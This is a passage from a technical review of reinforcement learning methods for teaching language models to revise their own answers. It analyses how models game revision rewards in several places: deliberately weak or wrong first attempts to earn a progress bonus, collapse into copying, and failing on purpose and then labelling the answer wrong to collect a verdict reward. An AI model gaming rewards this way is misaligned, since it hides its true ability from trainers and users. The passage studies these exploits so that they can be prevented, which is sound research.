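To stop the gaming, Tang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both left the first attempt out of the update, so that a reward for revising could no longer make a weak first attempt more likely. Other researchers take first attempts from a stored set of old outputs or reward each attempt separately. Most of these methods also stop rewarding good first attempts, so the model needs further training, during which the old problems can return.

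### Several revisions of one first attempt

Two-attempt training with GRPO normally samples eight complete outputs per question, each with its own first attempt. In the first stage of their final method, Tang and colleagues instead sample a single first program, run it, show the model the resulting chart, and sample eight revisions of that program. GRPO compares the revisions with each other and updates the model only on their tokens.

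A group of four shows why a weak start can't pay. Suppose one revision out of four is right, and the reward includes the progress bonus with α = 10. (Tang and colleagues used no bonus in this stage.)

| Second attempt | Reward if the shared first attempt was wrong | Reward if it was right | GRPO weight in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (one revision) | 11 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong (three revisions) | 0 | −10 | −0.58 |

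When all four outputs share a first attempt, its score shifts their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. If each output has its own first attempt, the shifts differ and subtracting the mean doesn't remove them.

With a flat bonus, the first score can still affect how the revisions are weighted relative to each other. If the shared chart scores 0.80 and the revisions score 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70, only the best one earns the extra 0.1, which raises its weight from 1.41 to 1.61, while the first attempt's tokens still receive nothing.

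Leaving those tokens out would block the exploit even if each revision had a different first attempt. Sharing one first attempt makes the comparison fairer, because revisions of a nearly correct program aren't compared with revisions of a very bad one. The model also generates nine programs per chart instead of sixteen. But it practises on only one mistake per chart in each update.

Tang and colleagues compared several arrangements on ChartMimic, using only the rule-based chart score and a small reward for correct format. In the table, "joint" means the update covers both programs and the reward is the second score, unless noted otherwise in the row.

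| Training | First score | Second score | Improved (%) | Made worse (%) | Repeated code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 46.9 |
| Half single answers, half revisions | 82.7 | 83.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 63.0 |
| Shared first attempt only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Shared first attempt, then joint | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Shared first attempt, then joint with η = 0.1 and w1 = 0.5 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 81.1 |

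Training on revisions alone gave the most improved charts and the least repeated code. First programs also improved, from 75.2 before reinforcement learning to 79.8. Training did not reward them, so practice at revising carried over. They still scored 2.0 points lower than with joint training, which gives the first program credit for the final result.

In the second row's run, half the samples were single answers, each rewarded for its own score, and the reward for revising was never applied to a first program. The model still repeated its code 63% of the time. Shielding the first attempt removes the incentive to game the reward, but it doesn't by itself prevent collapse to no correction.

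Joint training after the shared stage gave the best final score, 86.0. About three quarters of the 2.3-point rise between attempts came from programs that crashed on the first attempt and ran on the second. Charts that rendered both times gained only 0.55 points on average. Each stage lasted one pass through the data, so the two-stage run appears to have had twice as much reinforcement learning as the joint run, and the order of the stages may not explain the whole difference.

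A fairer comparison is with a model trained to write only one program, which scored 84.8 with the same kinds of reward. The two-stage model's first program scored 1.1 points lower and its second 1.2 points higher, so a user who runs the two-stage model only once is slightly worse off.

### When the bonus came back

When Tang and colleagues put the flat bonus and the weight on the first score back into the joint stage (last row of the table), the model repeated 81.1% of its programs, compared with 55.6% in the run that used the same reward without a shared stage. The revisions no longer improved on the first programs.

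That run changed two settings at once. The weight on the first score is the likelier cause of the copying, since repeating a good program earns one and a half times its score without any risk. Tang and colleagues report no run that adds only the bonus to the joint stage, which is the setting that had produced the crashing first programs. The exploit would probably return in such a run, because joint training puts the first program's tokens back into the update, the bonus still rewards a gap, and the model would by then be better at closing one.

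The published model, which also learned from a larger model's ratings of its charts, was trained without the bonus in both stages. The stages took 61 and 73 hours on 128 GPUs, with another 32 GPUs running the larger model. On its second attempt, the model repeated only 2.2% of its programs exactly, but 88% of charts kept the same score. Counting identical programs therefore understates how often a revision makes no meaningful difference.

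### The same table with the first attempt masked

Ding and colleagues kept the transition table that their model had learned to game, but changed which tokens its reward trained. In Stage I, they masked the first attempt, so its tokens still served as context for the second but contributed nothing to the reward part of the update. GSPO's importance ratio corrects for changes in the model since it produced a sample, and they computed this ratio from the second attempt alone. The table supplied 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%.

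This time the accuracy gap between the attempts widened gradually, and Ding and colleagues report no gaming. A deliberately wrong first answer would have earned as much reward as before, but that reward no longer trained the tokens of the first answer.

The masked run also differed in having a KL penalty on the first attempt and in using the recombined outputs described below, which Ding and colleagues had switched off in the gamed run. Recombination probably didn't cause the improvement. It adds more wrong-right samples to each group, so without a mask it would have reinforced wrong first attempts more often.

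Both attempts use the same weights, so training the second attempt can also change the first, which the mask can't prevent. As in SCoRe, the KL penalty limits this change.

Abbasloo and Cheng mask a different part of the exchange. They never train on the argument their model writes against its own answer, which keeps the model from learning to write objections it can easily dismiss.

### Unmasking the first attempt where the signals agree

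Masked training can't directly improve the first attempt, so Stage II removes the KL penalty and brings the first attempt back into the update. Ding and colleagues do this only when both attempts are right or both are wrong. In the other two cases, the reward would push the first attempt in the wrong direction:

| Outcome | Reward from the table | Should the first attempt become more likely? | First attempt in Stage II |
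|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-right | 1.0 | No | masked |
| Right-right | 0.75 | Yes | trained |
| Wrong-wrong | 0 | No | trained |
| Right-wrong | −0.25 | Yes | masked |

GRPO and GSPO subtract the group's average reward, so this rule works only if right-right scores above that average and wrong-wrong scores below it. Ding and colleagues build most groups with eight right and eight wrong second attempts. In these groups, the average reward from the table is always between 0.25 and 0.5, whatever the first attempts were, so the first attempt is pushed in the right direction.

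Some groups can't be balanced this way. When all eight original outputs end with a right answer, Ding and colleagues fill the group at random, reasoning that comparing the samples gives no signal. That would be true if the reward depended only on the final answer, but the reward table still scores wrong-right samples above right-right ones. The mask keeps the update from making the wrong first attempts more likely, but the update still makes the right ones less likely.

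The reverse happens when every second attempt in a group is wrong. If the group contains a right-wrong sample, the wrong-wrong samples score above the average, and the update reinforces their wrong first attempts. Both cases assume that Stage II keeps the table, as the published description implies. Ding and colleagues report no harm from this, but the simplest precaution would be to leave the first attempt masked in such groups.

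Their ablations average accuracy over seven benchmarks, with one figure per setting:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 62.2 |
| Supervised format training only | 63.4 |
| Plain GSPO, 8 sampled outputs | 66.6 |
| Both stages, no recombination | 67.4 |
| Both stages, random recombination | 68.6 |
| Stage II only | 69.8 |
| Plain GSPO, 16 sampled outputs | 70.7 |
| Full method | 71.7 |

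Skipping Stage I lowered the score by 1.9 points. The model trained only with Stage II still scored 7.6 points above the untrained one, so it evidently did not collapse as the fully unmasked run had. This is the best available evidence for selective unmasking. A direct test of the rule would go through Stage I and then unmask every first attempt, but Ding and colleagues don't report such a run.

With eight sampled outputs and no recombination, the two stages beat plain GSPO by only 0.8 points. Most of the full method's gain depends on recombination.

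### Recombining sampled answers

Real corrections are so rare that the model has little to learn from, even when the bonus is kept away from the first attempt. Ding and colleagues produce more of them by pairing the first attempt from one output with the second attempt from another. Eight outputs give 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, including the original eight.

Suppose that the model has collapsed, so that three of the eight outputs are right both times, five are wrong both times and none contains a correction. The 64 pairs then include:

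- 15 wrong-right
- 9 right-right
- 15 right-wrong
- 25 wrong-wrong

The trainer keeps the eight original pairs and adds eight more to balance right and wrong second attempts. Here it needs five more right ones and takes them from the wrong-right pairs, using right-right pairs only if those run out. It then draws three more at random from the pairs that end wrong. The final group has five corrections, while the original eight pairs had none, and the trainer adds them without rewarding the model for making new mistakes.

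Choosing pairs by the rules matters more than the extra samples. Random pairing raised the average from 67.4% to 68.6%, and rule-based pairing raised it to 71.7%.

Ding and colleagues report a headline figure of 0.72 for the time a training step takes when outputs are reused, relative to plain GSPO with 16 sampled outputs. But a step takes 27% longer than in GSPO with eight outputs (958 seconds against 753), which generates a similar amount of text, because the model must still learn from the larger group.

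The pairing works only if each attempt is a complete solution, because a second attempt that merely continued the first would make no sense after a different first attempt. Each example for supervised format training therefore contains two complete solutions, the first from the model and the second from a larger model that had seen the reference answer. When both came from the model itself, its outputs lost variety and later training gained less. In another test, training collapsed when first attempts were moved into the second position and second attempts into the first.

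Complete second solutions also have a drawback. A recombined second attempt was written in response to some other first attempt, so it can't point out the fault in the one it now follows. The prompt also tells the model to solve the problem again from scratch. Together, these may teach the model to produce a good second solution regardless of the first, which is useful but different from finding an error. In at least one printed example, the model both solves the problem again and finds its error. It first counts the years in which a chart exceeds 4% and misses one at 4.1%, then adds that year in its second attempt and mentions having overlooked it.

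Recombination also can't help with the hardest questions. If all eight second attempts are wrong, none of the 64 pairs contains a correction.

### A pool of past mistakes

The first attempt can also come from an earlier round of training. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) alternates two kinds of practice on maths problems. In the first, the model answers questions and learns by GRPO from whether each answer is right. The trainer saves the wrong answers to questions of medium difficulty, which the model got right in four to seven of 12 tries.

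Every fifth iteration, the trainer gives the model a question and one of these wrong solutions, tells it that the solution failed, and asks it to analyze the mistake and then write a corrected solution. The reward is 1 if the corrected solution is right, and the trainer applies it only to the tokens of the analysis. The old mistake is part of the prompt, so the update doesn't reinforce it. In the ordinary rounds, a wrong first answer lowers the reward, so storing mistakes doesn't reward the model for making more of them.

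When the reward trained only the analysis, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 64.8% over five sets of maths problems, and one with 7 billion averaged 77.8%. GRPO with the same settings for limiting the size of each update averaged 63.2% and 76.8%. When the reward trained all the tokens, the averages fell to 63.4% and 76.1%, about the same as GRPO for the smaller model and slightly below it for the larger. Restricting the reward to the analysis therefore accounts for nearly all of the method's benefit, but the differences are small enough that repeated runs would be needed to confirm them.

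These scores measure single answers, not revisions. The only direct evidence of better correction is the success rate on the stored mistakes, which rose during training from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0% for the smaller model and from 15.2% to 31.9% for the larger one. The starting rates are surprisingly low, given that the model had solved each of these questions in at least a third of its fresh attempts. Either the wrong solution in the prompt misled the model, or the required format left it less room to work through the problem than a normal answer does.

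The model can always treat the solution it is given as wrong, so it never practises deciding whether to revise, or leaving a right answer alone. A model trained only this way could well change right answers to wrong ones when asked to look again, and Li and colleagues don't test for that.

How often the trainer returns to old mistakes also matters. Li and colleagues tried intervals of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 iterations, and both models did best at 5. They suggest that very frequent switching makes training unstable, while long gaps let mistakes pile up until the model spends too much time on correction and too little on general reasoning.

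### Rewarding one step at a time

In programming, several groups have stopped rewarding sequences of attempts. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) gives the theoretical reason. However bad the last program was, a perfect programmer could write a correct one next, so a bad program loses at most the points for that one attempt. Researchers call such a task one-step recoverable. If a task has this property, training can reward each program on its own score alone.

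*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this argument. For each problem, a reference model writes 16 sequences of up to three programs, receiving a failing test as feedback after each one. Chen and colleagues keep only the sequences that contain at least one correct program and cut them into partial histories. The model being trained then continues each history with a single program, and its reward is the share of hidden tests the program passes.

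The earlier programs come from a file, and no reward depends on the difference between two programs, so a weak first program earns no bonus. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share solved rose by 9.0 points to 31.7% for one model with 8 billion parameters and by 6.2 points to 38.5% for another. These results matched or beat two methods that train on whole sequences. The models also kept improving their programs for up to eight turns, although they had trained on at most three.

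The main drawback is that the stored histories show the reference model's mistakes, and the model in training drifts away from them as it learns. This is the same distribution shift that hurt supervised training for self-correction. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far their objective can differ from the whole-sequence objective. The limit grows in proportion to the number of turns and to the square root of the allowed KL divergence from the reference model. The guarantee covers only models that stay near the reference, and large improvements may require moving away from it.

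One practical advantage of stored histories is that a designer can edit them. Chen and colleagues found that models abandon correct programs when a faulty test reports a failure. They inserted wrong test results into some of the histories, and the trained models became more resistant to misleading feedback.

Researchers still disagree about whether an early attempt should earn credit for a later success. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) study a model that is told by a checker after each attempt whether it passed, and that stops at its first success. They compare three ways of giving credit. The usual method credits the whole output when the second attempt succeeds, including the wrong first attempt. The naive method gives each attempt only its own score. The third, which they call calibrated, multiplies an attempt's score by the chance that all later attempts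 would fail.

An example shows why the multiplier is justified. Suppose the model passes 60% of first attempts and, after a failure, 50% of second ones, for a total of 80%. Raising the first pass rate by one point adds only 0.5 points to the total, because half of those problems would have passed on the second attempt anyway. Raising the second pass rate by one point adds 0.4, because the model makes a second attempt only 40% of the time. Calibrated credit gives the two attempts these weights, 0.5 and 0.4, while naive credit gives the first a weight of 1, which is too high. If the second attempt passed 90% of the time, the calibrated weight on the first would fall to 0.1. It can never be negative, so the model never gains by doing worse on the first attempt.

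Ildiz and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on MATH and on mazes. With calibrated credit, it solved the most problems within two attempts, mainly because its second attempts were better. With naive credit, it made the best first attempts and needed the fewest tries. On a third task, finding the shortest path through a chain of states, naive credit did worse than crediting the whole output. They explain that a failed attempt can help the next one succeed, and naive credit doesn't reward it for that.

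A failed program often reveals a useful test result, which bears directly on Chen and colleagues' assumption. For code, *MURPHY* (2025) takes the opposite approach and passes reward back from later programs to the ones they revised. One version gives an unsolved program a discounted average of the rewards that its revisions earned. Because the method does not subtract the first score, failing deliberately would not earn extra reward, as it can with a progress bonus.

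### Models that barely revise

Shielding assumes that the model sometimes produces a useful revision for the reward to reinforce. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of the model's wrong second programs, 93% were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini. The paper suggests that this limited ability to self-correct is why training collapses in small models, even with a strong KL penalty on the first attempt. If nearly every revision is a copy, eight revisions of one shared program all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them.

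The usual remedy is to teach revision by supervised training first. The same paper did this by pairing Qwen's first programs with Gemini's second ones. Tang et al. and Ding et al. also took their revision examples from larger models. Li et al. recommend a supervised stage for models that follow instructions poorly. But this extra step can do harm, as it did to the chart model's first programs.

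## Paying for the first answer and penalising harmful changes

Some designers keep both attempts in the training update, rather than excluding the first, and change the rewards. They reward a correct first answer, penalise changing a correct answer to a wrong one, or reward the model for judging correctly whether an answer is right.

### The weight on the first answer

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* turned to reward terms after a strong KL penalty on the first attempt made training of Qwen2.5-1.5B collapse. This model mostly copies its first program, so a penalty that keeps the first program close to what the original model would write probably does the same to the second. A version trained on supervised examples to write two different programs did not collapse under the same penalty, which supports that explanation.

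The paper's own method, CoCoS, drops the strong penalty and gives one reward to the whole output:

w1 × r1 + (r2 − r1)

r1 and r2 are the shares of unit tests that the first and second programs pass. The paper writes w1 as γ and sets it to 0.5 based on what worked in its experiments. It warns that a reward of r2 − r1 alone could lead the model to make its first program worse on purpose, so it adds the first term to prevent that.

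When w1 is 0.5, the added term only halves the incentive to write a worse first program. Collecting the two r1 terms gives r2 − (1 − w1) × r1, so for a given r2, a better first program lowers the total whenever w1 is below 1. The table treats the scores as all or nothing. As before, p is the chance of a correct second answer after a deliberately wrong first one, and q is the chance after a correct first one.

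| w1 | Wrong-right | Right-right | Wrong-wrong | Right-wrong | A weak start pays when | Needed p if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | p > q − 1 | any |
| 0.5 (CoCoS) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | p > q − 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | p > q | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | p > q + 0.5 | impossible |

At w1 = 0.5, a right first answer lowers the reward by 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the table that Ding and colleagues' model learned to game. At w1 = 1, the formula is the plain final-answer reward, and at w1 = 1.5 it is Wan and colleagues' table with every reward doubled. With three attempts and w1 = 0.5, the reward becomes r3 − 0.5 × r2 − 0.25 × r1, which subtracts part of the reward for each earlier program.

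Yet the paper reports better first programs as well as better revisions, with overall improvements of 35.8% on MBPP and 27.7% on HumanEval over its baselines. This may be because the model tends to copy its first program. If the second program repeats the first, the reward is 0.5 × r1, so a better first program gets a higher reward. Before training, only 2.0% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's programs changed between right and wrong at the second attempt (1.4% from wrong to right, 0.6% from right to wrong). The reward favours a worse first program only once a model can reliably write a bad program and then a good one. The choice of 0.5 may therefore be safe for a small model that rarely revises but not for a stronger one.

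### Penalties for spoiling a right answer

A penalty on right-to-wrong flips can reduce them in two ways. The model may learn to tell when its first answer is right, or it may just change its answers less often. Changing answers less often also reduces corrections, so a fair test has to count both right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips.

Xu and colleagues report both counts for ReCrit, which gives a reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and −1.0 for spoiling a correct one. They added one component at a time to Qwen3.5-9B and averaged the results over three sets of science questions. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of flips that were corrections. All figures are percentages.

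| Training | First answer right | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong | Second answer right | Share of flips that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 51 |
| Final-answer reward | 44.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 | 51 |
| Separate payments for the four outcomes | 45.9 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 | 69 |
| Tuned sizes for those payments | 46.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 51.2 | 77 |
| More credit for the second answer | 46.6 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 | 83 |
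| A separate model picks the final answer | 46.6 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 | 75 |

The final-answer reward made the model change its answers more often but did not improve the changes. Separate rewards nearly doubled the number of wrong answers it corrected and slightly reduced the number of correct answers it spoiled, so the model had not simply stopped revising. Tuning these rewards then cut spoiled answers by a third and left corrections almost unchanged.

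That last step is the closest ReCrit comes to testing the penalty, but it is weak evidence. It changes several rewards at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the −1.0. The spacing of the published percentages implies about 620 questions, so the drop from 3.3% to 2.2% is about seven questions. The rise in corrections from 3.9% to 7.5% is more than twenty questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

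The step added in the final row undoes much of the gain in caution. At test time, Xu and colleagues pass the question and the candidate answers to a second model of the same size, which reasons briefly and picks one. This raised corrections by 5.4 points and spoiled answers by 2.9, so the second model evidently re-solves some questions, although they describe its job as tidying up the answer format. The complete system spoils more right answers than the untrained model (4.6% against 2.7%). For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, spoiled answers rise from 1.4% to 5.5% and corrections from 0.3% to 19.1%.

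The extra model also inflates ReCrit's lead over the untrained 9B model in the main results, because the untrained model's score there is the same as in the ablation, where it ran without the extra model. Without the extra model, ReCrit reaches 53.0%, still well above the 47.4% from GRPO with a final-answer reward.

Since a correction earns 1.0 and two right answers earn 0.6, ReCrit could reward a weak first answer, though most of the credit goes to the second answer, which limits the incentive. On the 9B model, first answers were slightly better with the four rewards than with the final-answer reward. On the 4B model, first-answer accuracy averaged 37.9% with the four rewards, against 41.1% for GRPO and 39.2% for the untrained model. The gap with GRPO isn't good evidence that the model was gaming the reward, because ReCrit puts little credit on first answers and GRPO gives the model more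 incentive to improve them, which would produce such a gap by itself.

The small penalty for two wrong answers also mattered. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.48% to 5.09%, but raising it to 0.4 sharply reduced corrections and increased spoiled answers. The reward arithmetic explains part of this, because a heavier penalty for staying wrong increases the gain from fixing a wrong answer relative to the loss from spoiling a right one. With no penalty, changing answers is worthwhile only if the model fixes at least 1.6 for each one it spoils. At 0.4, the ratio drops to 1.14. The arithmetic doesn't explain the fall in corrections, which Xu and colleagues suggest happens because the model overreacts to criticism.

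Han and colleagues charge for every revision, including successful ones, and pay separately for a right final answer. They varied the two weights on Qwen2.5-3B and report average accuracy on five sets of maths problems:

| Weight on final answer | Weight on revision payments | Average accuracy (%) | Chance of success needed to revise a known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30.96 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 29.86 | 43% |
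| 2 | 1 | 29.71 | 14% |

The last column is calculated from Han and colleagues' rewards, assuming the model is certain its first answer is wrong. The required chance of success triples from the bottom row to the middle one, yet the two accuracies differ by less than 0.2 points. Either the model responds weakly to these rewards, or the differences are noise. Han and colleagues don't publish flip rates for the three settings, and accuracy alone can't show whether the model judges better or revises less. Their full method beats ordinary GRPO by 0.7 to 2.6 points on three models and cuts the length of answers to MATH problems by nearly half. Fewer needless revisions would explain the shorter answers.

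### Paying the model to judge its own answer

Revision depends on the model's judgement of its first answer, so Han and colleagues train that judgement first. The model earns one reward if its first answer is right and another if the verdict at the end of its critique is correct. The update leaves out any revision that follows.

After this stage, the share of correct verdicts rose from 56% to 87%. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B approved nearly all of its right answers, but only 41% of the answers it approved were right. After the stage, 75% of the answers it approved were right, but it approved only 76% of its right answers.

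But a reward for correct verdicts has its own exploit. A model that writes an obviously wrong answer and then calls it wrong earns the full verdict reward. Let c be the chance that an honest attempt is right, and a the chance that the model judges an honest attempt correctly. With weights wa for the answer and wv for the verdict, deliberate failure pays when

c < (wv / wa) × (1 − a).

After supervised training but before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B judged about 66% of its answers correctly. At that accuracy, if the answer and the verdict have equal weight in the reward, the model would earn more reward by failing on purpose on questions it solves less than about 34% of the time. This threshold rises to about 69% if the answer has half the verdict's weight, and falls to 17% if the verdict has half the answer's weight.

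Han and colleagues tried all three settings on that model. Average accuracy was 25.95% with equal weights, 27.73% with the verdict's weight halved, and 13.12% with the answer's weight halved. In the last setting, the score on MATH fell from 65.2% to 40.2%. They conclude that learning to answer correctly is the main driver of training and that the verdict reward works best as a supplement. These results are also consistent with the exploit. Counting the answers that the model got wrong and correctly labelled as wrong would help show whether the exploit contributed, but they don't report that count for each setting.

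### Arguing against one's own answer

Abbasloo and Cheng instead reward the model's verdict on an argument. In Self-Disagreement, the model writes an argument against its first answer, even if that answer is right. It does this in a separate context, without seeing the reference answer. Back in its original role, it judges whether the answer proposed in the argument is correct, then gives a final answer.

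A single reward covers both answers and the ruling. It adds 1 for each right answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling, and subtracts 0.5 for giving up a right answer or for refusing a valid objection. If the first answer and the argument are both wrong, a right final answer adds 2, since the model can't reach it by choosing between them. If the first answer or the ruling is unreadable, the whole reward is −0.75.

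| First answer | Answer in the argument | Reward if the final answer is right | Reward if it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | either | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| wrong | right | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The table leaves out the ruling. With equal penalties, keeping a right answer and accepting a valid objection are each worth 1.5, so a model that thinks one side is right should back the side more likely to be right. Abbasloo and Cheng argue that a penalty only for giving up right answers would make a model more stable but less willing to revise. Rewarding only the final answer has a different fault, because a model that drops a right answer and later recovers it still gets the full reward.

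They also trained two runs with the penalty for refusing a valid objection raised from 0.5 to 2. By the arithmetic above, the model should then switch answers when the objection has a one-in-three chance of being valid, rather than an even chance. The trained models kept right answers 5.3 percentage points less often and accepted valid objections 6.5 points more often. The average of the two rates didn't change measurably. The larger penalty thus made the models give way more readily, with no sign that they got better at judging when to do so.

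Even the reward for a correct ruling mostly shifts the balance between keeping right answers and accepting valid objections. In one version, the model had to give a ruling but earned no reward for a correct one. Adding the reward of 0.4 made the model keep right answers 6.2 percentage points more often and accept valid objections 7.6 points less often, again with no clear change in the average. However, it lowered the share of all questions on which Qwen3-8B gave up a right answer from 2.9% to 1.0%.

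A comparison of seven rewards on Qwen3-8B, with one training run each, suggests what does help. Every run used the full exchange, and only the payments and the request for a ruling varied. Four of them are:

| What the reward covers | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 69.1 | 60.6 |
| First and final answers, equally | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| The same plus both penalties, the doubled payment and the format rule, without a ruling | 68.2 | 59.9 |
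| Everything, with the ruling | 70.9 | 72.2 |

Rewarding the final answer after a real argument gave most of the gain. Adding the penalties, the doubled reward and the format rule then removed that gain, until the model also had to judge the argument. Each setup was run only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but an eight-point drop is a good reason to test penalties before adopting them.

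A fifth run in that comparison should have encouraged weak first answers. It cut the reward for the first answer to 0.5 and added 0.3 for a correction that the model made itself. If the argument was also wrong, a wrong first answer and a right final one received 2.3, while two right answers received 1.5. First answers were still right 70.6% of the time, one question fewer than with the full reward. However, Abbasloo and Cheng measured this at only step 150, and Ding and colleagues' model began gaming its reward after about 200 steps, so gaming could have appeared later.

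### Results and checks for gaming

Abbasloo and Cheng tested final answers on nine public benchmarks, with each model arguing against itself. Their average accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.9% to 37.8% for Gemma-2 9B. The trained models' final answers were less than a percentage point more accurate than their first answers, so most of the gain comes from better first answers and from no longer losing accuracy after objections.

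They then gave every model the same first answers and the same objections from 17 sources, and counted the cases where only the first answer or only the objection was right. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a valid objection | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single answers | 51.7 | 85.1 | 68.4 |
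| Qwen3-8B | Plain revision, with a right-to-wrong penalty | 49.7 | 86.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Judging its own answer | 51.7 | 86.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 49.6 | 88.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 58.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 24.8 | 93.2 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Single answers | 22.3 | 94.6 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Plain revision, with a right-to-wrong penalty | 25.3 | 94.9 | 60.1 |
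| Gemma-2 9B | Judging its own answer | 29.7 | 93.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 31.9 | 93.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 63.0 | 76.2 |

Much of the change in Qwen3-8B is stubbornness. After training, it kept right answers 36 points more often but accepted valid objections 26 points less often. To test whether training had also improved judgement, Abbasloo and Cheng biased the untrained model towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. In tests with arguments from Gemini-3.8-flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, the trained Qwen3-8B still had a higher average of the two rates than the biased model, by 17.7 and 9.9 points. The trained Gemma-2 9B led by 10.4 and 7.0 points. They needed stronger biases than they had fixed in advance to match Qwen3-8B, but the trained models were evidently better at judging when to keep an answer.

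By contrast, an earlier method called persuasion-balanced training made a model more likely to keep its answer without making it better at choosing when to do so. Abbasloo and Cheng tested the method's released Llama-3.1-8B model, which kept its answer 15.1 points more often than the original model and accepted valid objections 14.7 points less often.

When both the first answer and the objection were wrong, Qwen3-8B found the right answer 4.3% of the time after training, up from 3.5% before. This part of the test comes closest to correcting one's own mistake, and doubling the reward for it had very little effect.

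Abbasloo and Cheng checked that first answers had not got worse. They also checked for copying, since a model could raise its score by always adopting the objection's answer. The final answer repeated the objection's answer 69.3% of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, 70.5% when the model gave no ruling, and 39.3% to 41.9% in the runs that rewarded a ruling.

A model that never changed its answer would also pass this check, and copying fell partly because the model kept its answer more often, so the check adds little to the table above.

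### A low flip rate under one prompt

The SCoRe-trained Gemini model rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after a neutral instruction to look again, but in the table above, SCoRe-trained Qwen3-8B abandoned half of its right answers when given a wrong argument. Training for accuracy didn't help either. Over 290 steps of single-answer training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, but the share of right answers it abandoned after an objection also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%.

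These are different models and tasks, but the same contrast appears within a single model, untrained Qwen3-8B. It kept an answer 95% of the time when asked to review it once more, but kept a right answer only 53% of the time when faced with a wrong argument. A fixed prompt with no objection gives the model little reason to change its mind, so a low right-to-wrong rate under that prompt may be weak evidence of how firmly the model will hold its answer when someone disagrees.

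The failure of SCoRe-trained models in these tests doesn't count against SCoRe as a way to teach a model to find its own mistakes, because resisting an opponent is a different skill from revising unprompted. Abbasloo and Cheng agree, and note that SCoRe's second attempt gives the model no opposing case to judge, so the models had never practised weighing an argument in training. The tests also used an unfamiliar prompt that asked for a ruling, but the format alone doesn't explain the failure. Removing that request made Qwen3-8B give up right answers more often and didn't help Gemma-2 9B beyond the variation between runs.

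Abbasloo and Cheng always give the model an objection before its second answer, so their results don't show whether Self-Disagreement helps a model that is simply asked to check its work.
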